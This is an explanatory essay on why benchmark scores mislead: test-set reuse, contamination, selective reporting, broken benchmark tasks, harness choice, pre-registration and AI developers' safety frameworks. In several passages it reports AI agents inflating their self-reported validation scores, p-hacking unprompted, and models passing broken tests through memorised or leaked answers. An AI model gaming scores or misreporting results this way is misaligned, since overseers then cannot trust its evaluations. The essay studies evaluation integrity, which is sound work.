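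The ranking is less reliable if only one competing design is tuned on the test set. By the published averages, the second-ranked design would have taken first place on three of the five benchmarks if it alone had been tuned that way. On MRPC, the leading design scored 86.23% when tuned on validation data. The runner-up scored 85.96% when tuned on validation data and 87.13% when tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison favours the test-tuned model.

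Choosing by test score can raise a developer's chance of reaching a fixed pass mark, because the mark does not rise along with the developer's score as rivals' scores would. Suppose the advice company's assistant has a true accuracy of 84%, which gives it a 21% chance of scoring at least 850 out of 1,000. If choosing by test score adds 0.12 percentage points, the average gain on CIFAR-10, the chance rises only to about 24%. If it adds 1.3 points, the average on MRPC, the chance rises to about 61%. (Both figures assume that the gain moves the score without changing its spread.) MRPC is the closer comparison, because its models scored between 81% and 86% on roughly 750 test examples, whereas the CIFAR-10 test parts had roughly 11,000.

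The fact that the gain was smaller than run-to-run variation is therefore not very reassuring. A team can average out ordinary variation by repeating the test, because it lowers a score about as often as it raises it. Choosing by test score only raises the score, so repeating the choice doesn't remove the error. With a gain of 1.3 points and variation of about the same size, the typical weak assistant has moved from just below the mark to just above it.

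The experiment probably understates what a determined team would gain. The researchers drew all 30 combinations at random, so no model depended on an earlier score. Their result therefore measures the winner's curse rather than adaptive reuse, although they call it adaptive overfitting. They list random search among the study's limits, because engineers and more sophisticated search programs concentrate on whatever has worked so far. They also measured a single round of tuning, while a widely used benchmark goes through many rounds by many groups. One extra run with 100 combinations and more data gave similar results to the run with 30, so a modest increase in random search seems to add little.

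### AI agents that see their scores

AI agents that write and revise code come closer to adaptive reuse, since they use each score to decide what to try next. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on measuring the speed of agents that operate a computer, contains a small example. Running a model on all 107 tasks of the OSWorld2 benchmark is slow, so the researchers asked a coding agent to find a way to choose 32 tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. The agent had results from six models and could change both how to choose the tasks and how to calculate the prediction.

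For each method the agent proposed, the researchers fitted the method to five of the models and measured its error on the sixth, rotating through all six. They told the agent only the resulting validation error. They also tested each method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw. Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.00.

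The agent did this with a single number as feedback, which shows that withholding details is a weak protection when there is very little data. In effect, the agent was fitting its method to six data points, and a test of 1,000 questions gives much more protection. The example consists of one search and one withheld model, so it can't show how often agents overfit or by how much on average.

*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, cites a larger experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) on MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions. An agent earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entrants. When the researchers chose each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. A medal works much like a pass mark, so this is fairly direct evidence that choosing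 by test score can turn a substantial number of failures into passes. Some of the extra medals may have gone to submissions that were better despite their lower validation scores. The researchers would need a third set of data to separate those from submissions that were only lucky.

According to *AIRA_2*, an agent's validation and test scores diverge because agents find ways to improve the scores they report about themselves, and because they use the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final model. Faulty code can also inflate a validation score, and a search for the highest score will tend to select versions that benefit from such faults. This is another reason to test the grading software on known answers before tuning starts.

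*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why agents often overfit only slightly in ordinary machine-learning research, even after querying the same validation set many times. Its title suggests that this is because a result with a short description cannot contain much accidental detail about the validation set. This explanation is consistent with the counting argument for adaptive reuse, in which fewer possible versions mean a smaller possible error.

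A study of such agents also has to measure the gap between validation and test results in a way that suits the decision. *FML-bench* (2026) subtracts an agent's improvement on the test set from its improvement on the validation set. A positive difference suggests overfitting, though a harder test set could also produce one. The benchmark's results give the absolute size of the gap, which doesn't distinguish an agent that did worse than expected on the test from one that did better. The direction matters for a pass mark because only an inflated score leads to a false pass.

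Agents can tune an analysis, not only a model. Trying one analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result is called p-hacking. Thomas and colleagues state that AI systems that carry out whole research projects often p-hack without being told to, citing Luo and colleagues (2025) and Asher and colleagues (2026).

### Whether a tuned result carries over

Vaccaro shows how much room an experiment on language models leaves for such a search. The 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment combine nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores across the versions ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like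 anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

Some of that range probably reflects real differences between questions. A model, like a person, may be easy to anchor on one question and not on another, so opposite results for two questions can both be correct. Vaccaro describes the simulation as illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring. The simulation measures how much opportunity researchers have to report results selectively, not how often they do so.

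Thomas and colleagues tested whether a selected result survives a change of model. They built two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a language model had to identify which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI, but all the reviews dated from 2020, before such models were widely available. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to pick the day with fewer calories in each pair. The second day was lower in about half of the pairs. The researchers tried 11 set-ups, which differed in the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model received one item at a time or ten.

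A set-up produced a false finding if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. For each false finding, the researchers checked whether the same set-up also produced one with the next model released. The count in the last row of the table comes from their full results and covers every combination of model and set-up that gave usable answers.

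| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, not repeated with the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| All combinations without a false finding | 174 of 197 (88%) | 140 of 184 (76%) |

The last row helps explain the percentages above it. In the diary task, a set-up that had produced a false finding was only slightly more likely than a randomly chosen one to produce another. Most of those findings were probably luck, since choosing by coin toss would favour the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the review task, 26% of the false findings recurred, although only 12% of all combinations produced one, so some set-ups pushed successive models in the same direction.

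The method is still useful, because lucky results are what a researcher finds by searching. But the 73% largely measures how easily chance produced a false finding in the first place. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose the low threshold of 53% to make small shifts visible. They note that the usual 5% significance level corresponds to 59% in the diary task. Only two of the 184 combinations reached that level, and neither set-up reached it again with the next model.

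The researchers then applied the method to their own study. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven set-ups had produced false findings with the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not do so with Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was missing from the registered list of pilot models because it had come out shortly before registration. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say that it does not affect the registered analysis, but all seven set-ups come from that model. Starting from the model before it, GPT 5.3 Chat, would give five false findings, none of which recurred with Grok 4.20, so the conclusion is the same. It rests, however, on one new model and 100 items per task.

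A dishonest researcher could try to choose the set-up whose false finding is most likely to recur. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies, and at least 60% of the false findings still failed to recur. They also planted real effects in the diary data, and the next model detected these about as often as a second run of the same model did. The method adds little delay, as the median wait for an eligible model was about ten days. But waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have been enough to prevent false findings, since four of the six models released after the registration still produced one with at least one set-up.

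### Six researchers and a registration form

Thomas and colleagues simulated the dishonest researcher with a fixed list of set-ups. Hofman and colleagues instead watched real people use their two-part registration form, but only six doctoral students took part. Each student had a 90-minute video session to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, the researchers gave the students data with shuffled outcomes, which showed what the variables looked like but not which predictors worked.

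The students found it harder to commit to their choices than to fill in the form. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, and the researchers had to remind several students to settle on their variables. Hofman and colleagues think it likely that, without the form, several would have tried both framings and chosen between them based on the training results. In one clear case of keeping to the plan, a student who had registered a method for filling in missing answers came to prefer another during training but used the registered one anyway.

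Of the three students who said they would go back to the test data after a disappointing score, one said they would try a smaller model, and another said they would vary the settings and then test combinations of predictors. Nobody tested whether they would actually do so.

The study can't show how much difference the form made, because there was no group working without it. Two of the researchers sat in on each session and issued reminders, so the students probably kept to their plans better than they would have alone. The students also had nothing to lose from a low score. Five of the six saw some benefit in the form, including two of the three who would have reused the test data. A company that introduces registration therefore can't assume that engineers who welcome it have understood the rule about the test set.

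### A primary endpoint in a biology trial

Registration matters most when a study produces many results, any of which could be presented as the main finding. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The rest could use only the internet.

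A primary endpoint is the one outcome that researchers choose in advance to answer their main question. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks in the workflow. The P values below are one-sided, so each is the probability of a difference at least as favourable to the language models as the one observed, if the models had no effect.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Result |
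|---|---|---|---|
| Primary endpoint: all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | P = 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, estimated afterwards from all the tasks together | | | 1.42 times as high; 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hong and colleagues named the primary endpoint in advance, so the first row is the paper's main result and the others are secondary or exploratory. Otherwise, someone could have led with the third row to argue that language models help beginners, or stopped at the first to argue the opposite. The precaution was sensible because the trial tested four individual tasks besides the combined endpoint. If the models were useless for all four, at least one of four independent tests at the 5% level would still give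 a significant result about 19% of the time. Repeating the tests on the participants with good attendance adds further chances of a false positive.

According to the paper, the researchers registered the trial with AsPredicted before the participants began. They registered the detailed statistical plan separately, after the trial had started but before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used language models. Blinding can provide much of the same protection as an early time stamp, because a researcher who cannot tell the groups apart cannot choose the analysis that favours one of them. The researchers could still see that few people in either group were succeeding, so on the second day they relaxed the condition for moving on from a preliminary pipetting exercise. The paper reports this change, and also says that they fitted the model behind the 1.42 after seeing the results.

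Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates on the primary endpoint of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimated ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models making success more than twice as likely or much less likely.

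This matters because a low result is convenient for AI developers. Suppose a developer had set a capability trigger at a doubling of beginners' success, and followed the cautious rule of acting unless the data rule out the trigger. This trial didn't rule out a doubling, so the developer would have to act even though the primary endpoint showed no benefit. Registering an endpoint prevents researchers from hiding an unwelcome result among welcome ones, but it doesn't make a failure to find an effect evidence that there is none. A developer should therefore register the upper limit it will accept along with the endpoint, and check beforehand that the trial is large enough to produce such a limit.

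The trial also did not fully elicit the models' capabilities. Participants had four hours of general training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools could help more. In the later analysis, which was not pre-registered, people with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is still a reason to run another trial with an endpoint that counts partial progress.

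### Pass marks in a working team

None of these studies gave a development team a pass mark and observed how it responded. They leave open whether engineers neglect a subset that is far below its mark, as the incentives suggest they would, and whether hiding subset scores reduces inflation enough to justify the slower repairs. They also didn't test whether teams that had registered a decision rule released fewer systems that later proved faulty than teams that had not.

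Part of this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give many teams the same assistant to improve and the same 1,000-question test. After each version, a randomly chosen half of the teams would learn their score on every subset of the test, and the rest would learn only whether they had passed. The researchers would then test each team's final version on 1,000 new questions. The drop from its last score on the reused test would measure how much that score was inflated. Chance variation between the two sets of questions would give this drop a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If detailed feedback inflated scores by 1.3 points and pass-or-fail feedback did not inflate them, the experiment would need about 25 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if some teams tuned much harder than others.

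Fifty teams of engineers would be expensive, but AI agents could replace them at much lower cost. Such an experiment could show how far each kind of feedback lets a score differ from the true value. It would show much less about whether a safety officer keeps to the registered threshold when an assistant scores 849 and the company has already announced the launch.

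## What happened to public benchmarks under heavy use

Thousands of researchers have tuned models against the same public benchmarks for years, far more tuning than any laboratory experiment could arrange. Without a control group, a rising score is hard to interpret, because the models may simply have improved. But even a correctly calculated score on a sound test can mislead, for any of four reasons:

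- Adaptive overfitting: developers have fitted the accidents of one test set, and the gain vanishes on fresh questions of the same kind.
- Contamination: the training data contained the questions or their answers.
- Selective reporting: the developer measured several versions and published only the best score.
- A gain that does not extend: the model has improved at this kind of question, fresh ones included, but not at the work the test stands for.

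### Two image tests, built again

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are good places to look for adaptive overfitting, because researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. On ImageNet, most papers used the same images for development and for the final score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a new test set for each benchmark by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they returned to the larger collection that had supplied the original images. They then ran existing models on the new test sets, which had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

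Every model did worse. The losses ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where they amounted to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, as these examples show:

| Model | Original test | New test | Loss in points | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 and 14 |
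| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 and 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 and 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 and 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 and 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide each loss into three parts: overfitting to the old images, a difference in difficulty between old and new images, and luck in drawing the new sample. Luck can't explain much, since 10,000 images give a 95% confidence interval of at most one point either way. Overfitting and difficulty can't be separated for a single model, but the models spanned a decade. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have made them lose more, but they lost less. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones.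 The researchers also reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly using only the easiest of their candidate images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had reported the same pattern in an earlier round.

However, a model near 100% accuracy has few points left to lose, so a harder test would by itself lower the best models' scores less, and this could hide some overfitting. One way to check is to convert each accuracy into standard deviations on a normal curve, a scale on which a uniformly harder test lowers every model's score by about the same amount. On this scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table lost between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend from weakest to strongest, so greater difficulty is enough to explain the losses. On ImageNet, the two weakest of the eight models listed lost about 0.32 and the other six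 about 0.35. That difference could reflect perhaps one point of overfitting, which is no more than the sampling error.

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Throughout a competition, entrants see their scores on one set of hidden answers, but the final ranking comes from a separate set that the organisers use only once. If the organisers split one pool of examples at random, both sets are equally difficult, and any drop in score beyond chance must be overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in over 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, a result it describes as somewhat surprising. The similarity between models and the habit of reacting only to clear improvements may partly explain this. Another likely reason is that entrants know the final set decides who wins, so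 overfitting the public set only hurts their own chances. Companies that publish benchmark scores usually don't face a second, hidden test.

These results are less reassuring for a company with a fixed pass mark than for one comparing two models. Recht and colleagues carefully followed a documented procedure and still produced tests that were about ten points harder. The advice company's outside firm could easily do the same with its next 1,000 questions, and a good version 2 would then fail. The company can detect such a shift by also running the frozen version 1 on the new questions. Better still, it can commission 3,000 questions at once, divide them randomly into three tests and keep two sealed. Recht and colleagues would have liked to use a set held back this way, but knew of none for either benchmark.

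### The case for benchmarks that everyone reuses

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, uses this record to defend benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. CIFAR-10 alone appears in more than 15,000 papers. Hardt argues that the benchmarks still guided the field towards better models, contrary to what the theory predicted.

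Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over to new data even though accuracies do not. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, which in turn agrees with rankings on many other data sets. Researchers also built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked the same as on ImageNet. Hardt calls rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

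If he is right, a reused benchmark can be good evidence that version 2 is better than version 1 but poor evidence that version 2 answers 85% of users' questions acceptably. A pass mark depends on the absolute score, which is the part of the result that fails to replicate.

Hardt also doubts that rankings will stay so stable with language models. Developers train these models on much of the internet, and nobody outside the company knows what data a model was trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared for the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test. Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. When models match or exceed the people who grade them, developers turn to other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own answers. Hardt writes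 that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

Unknown training data also weakens the method Recht and colleagues used. If a language model does worse on new questions of equal difficulty, the cause may be adaptive overfitting or contamination, since both raise scores only on the old questions. Their argument from later models also fails, because later models may have been trained on more copies of the test.

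### Many versions, one published score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The questions are always new, so contamination and ordinary test reuse matter less than on a fixed test. The scores come from a statistical model that estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

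In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million comparisons and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of their models. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Developers were allowed to publish only their best score and discard the rest.

Singh and colleagues tested what this could gain by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, although they had looked about equally good in internal tests. Singh and colleagues also simulated choosing among many versions, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

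LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputes both the numbers and the account of its rules. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions, which determines how large the increase looks. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new users vote on the released model. It points out that the identical model's two scores lie within each other's margins of error. It also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit several versions, as capacity allows.

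Much of the disagreement is about two different effects, luck and real differences between versions. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would lead by about 14 points through luck alone, which is close to LMArena's figure. The scores in the experiment were less precise, with standard errors of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would lead by about 21. Any increase beyond what luck explains has to come from real differences between versions, which may have existed between the two variants of the larger model. Fresh votes remove only the part due to luck, and LMArena thinks it is good to help developers find their best version.

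Overlapping margins do mean that the two scores don't differ reliably. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores that differ only by chance gains about 6 points on average. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product.

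Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer may test at once, for example to three. This would amount to a score freeze with the operator keeping the record. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but readers still can't learn from the label that the published model was the best of 27, or how badly the other 26 did.

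### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 as part of its work on the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Before the release, experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems three times. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. The same kind of score could therefore serve both as advertising for a model and as evidence of whether it had reached a capability threshold.

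In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

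These percentages apply only to the 138 audited problems. Of those, 82 were faulty, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If a model can't solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score is 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A developer who had set a capability trigger at 85%, thinking it cautious, would then have chosen a threshold above any legitimate score.

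The audit also covered only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that raise scores by accepting bad repairs. The advice company avoids this bias by reviewing all its questions before the run.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had one model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. The questioning model had access to the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure its questions had not revealed too much. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

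GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which release of the software had introduced it. If all 31 successes came from memorized information like this, they account for 6.2 percentage points, compared with a 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

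The Decoder, a news site, noted that retiring the benchmark might also suit OpenAI, because a contaminated test can make rivals look better. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

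The score of 80.3% is itself a sign of trouble. It means the model solved 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tasks are broken because their tests accept incomplete repairs, and a model can pass those without inside information. But the agents found this to be the main fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. That leaves at least 26 successes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks with some other fault, usually one that makes a sound repair fail. The model may have guessed what those tests required or had inside information about them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied the repair from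 the project's stored history. That leak was in the test environment, so new training data would have made no difference.

Models did become much better at programming over those months, and the rise in Pro scores may have been mostly real. But readers cannot tell from the score alone how much of the 57 points came from skill, and anyone who had tied a decision to 80% on Pro would have had to make it using a test in which nearly a third of the tasks were faulty.

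### Correcting a frozen score

Scores on a faulty test need revising, even when a score freeze is meant to prevent it. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a useful precedent. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a public notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow after human checks. The new version came out in June, and the old one is still available. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 deleted problems out of 350, or 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models again stayed similar.

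Epoch AI had dealt with smaller faults before, and the right repair depended on where the fault lay, as the log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows. In January 2026 it found faults in two of the hardest problems. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other problem was itself wrong, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%. This saved money, but a weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem missed the chance to gain about two points. Epoch AI recorded each change with a date, an explanation and usually a new version number. When it raised the computing budget per problem tenfold in 2025, it also changed the version number and reran a selection of recent strong models, because scores under the old budget were no longer comparable.

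The advice company can follow the same pattern and keep its freeze. It never overwrites the original score, and it records each correction as a second entry beside it, with the date, the reason and the new score. Reviewers should examine every question without knowing which ones the assistant got wrong, and the company should announce the review before anyone calculates its effect on the result. The company should apply the correction to every version it still compares.

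Under the registration for version 2, a faulty question stays in the score once the run has started, so a correction can't turn a failure into a pass. That is reasonable for two or three bad questions in 1,000. If 42% were faulty, hardly any assistant could reach 85%, and holding to the result would be pointless. The company could add a rule that makes the test invalid if, for example, outside reviewers who have not seen the marks find more than 20 faulty questions. An invalid test still counts as a failure, so the assistant would not be released because of a correction, but it would get a new test.

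Correcting FrontierMath raised the scores, so a model that had stayed below a capability trigger on the old version might be above it on the corrected one. A developer who finds such faults should regrade the old answers and reopen the decision, even if the model is already in use.

FrontierMath also shows how hard it is to keep questions private. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. Anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Epoch AI ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's servers for data security.

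### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The organisation behind it, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, a model takes along only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort:

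| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

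OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had scored 7.8% in the official harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Both kinds of score are useful because the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a customer with OpenAI's tools might get. ARC Prize now publishes both, clearly labelled.

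OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. Many accounts caused confusion by comparing this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. On the same harness, the score still rose substantially, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

A score fixed in advance therefore means little unless the harness and its settings are fixed too. The table contains 12 scores for one model, and a developer free to choose among them afterwards could justify almost any figure from 17.5% up. The right harness depends on the decision. For a release decision, the advice company should test the assistant in the harness its users will get. If the same games served as a capability trigger at, say, 80%, the developer should use the Provider Adapter score, because a determined user would find a harness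 at least that good.

### What each safeguard can cure

A higher benchmark score may not reflect improvement on the task itself, even if the questions are sound, the harness is right and the score holds up on fresh questions of the same kind. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its success rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks they cared about. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish how real users would vote. The experiment still illustrates the problem, because the model had learned to write the kind of answers ArenaHard rewards and would have scored well on new questions from the same source too.

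Registration, a score freeze and fresh questions each deal with different parts of the problem:

| Why the score misleads | Registering the plan | Freezing the score | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Limits it, by capping the number of tests | Preserves the last score from before the tuning | Cure it |
| Contamination | Helps only if the plan demands questions newer than the training data | No help | Cure it for as long as they stay private |
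| Selective reporting | Cures it if the plan names one version and an outsider holds the record | Cures it if the developer has to publish every frozen score | Remove the luck from the best score, but leave the other attempts hidden |
| A gain that does not extend to the task | No help | No help | No help if they are of the same kind |

Fresh questions are the most effective safeguard in this table and also the most expensive. Registration and freezing cost little and mainly reduce selective reporting, which fresh questions cannot fully prevent. Results from image benchmarks and Kaggle suggest that adaptive overfitting is often the smallest of the four problems, at least where tests are large, which is a reason not to spend the whole budget on preventing it. The theory's much larger figures still apply to small subsets and to automated searches that submit thousands of versions.

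For the last row, the company needs evidence from outside the test. The outside firm writes questions it thinks users might ask, and over several rounds the engineers will learn what those questions are like, even if they never see the next set. The company could collect a few hundred real questions from version 1's testers or a similar service, with the consent of the people who asked them, and have the same graders mark the answers. It could register beforehand how far the score on these questions may fall below the score on the firm's. If version 2 got 87% of the firm's questions right and 74% of the real ones, the 87% would be accurate for the firm's questions but would overstate how well version 2 answers users' questions.

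## How AI developers have used thresholds in release decisions

The largest AI developers publish rules, known as safety frameworks, that connect test results to decisions. These frameworks deal mainly with capability triggers. Developers' decisions under them show how people treat a threshold when a launch depends on it, although most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

### From a test result to a decision

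OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They are biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two triggers. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model. A decision goes through these steps:

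1. Testers run automated tests on the model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a trigger. To find out what a capable attacker could achieve, the testers use the strongest settings, the best harness available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can decide that the model has reached the trigger or that it has not, or it can ask for slower and more thorough tests, such as laboratory studies.
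3. If the model has reached the trigger, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger ones.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

When a score is above the indicative threshold, the group still applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. At the advice company, by contrast, a score of 37 out of 50 is a failure regardless of anyone's judgment. If every score stays below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the trigger and recommend nothing further. Setting an indicative threshold too high is therefore a worse mistake than setting it too low, because nobody has to look more closely at a model that stays under it.

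### Thresholds in numbers and in words

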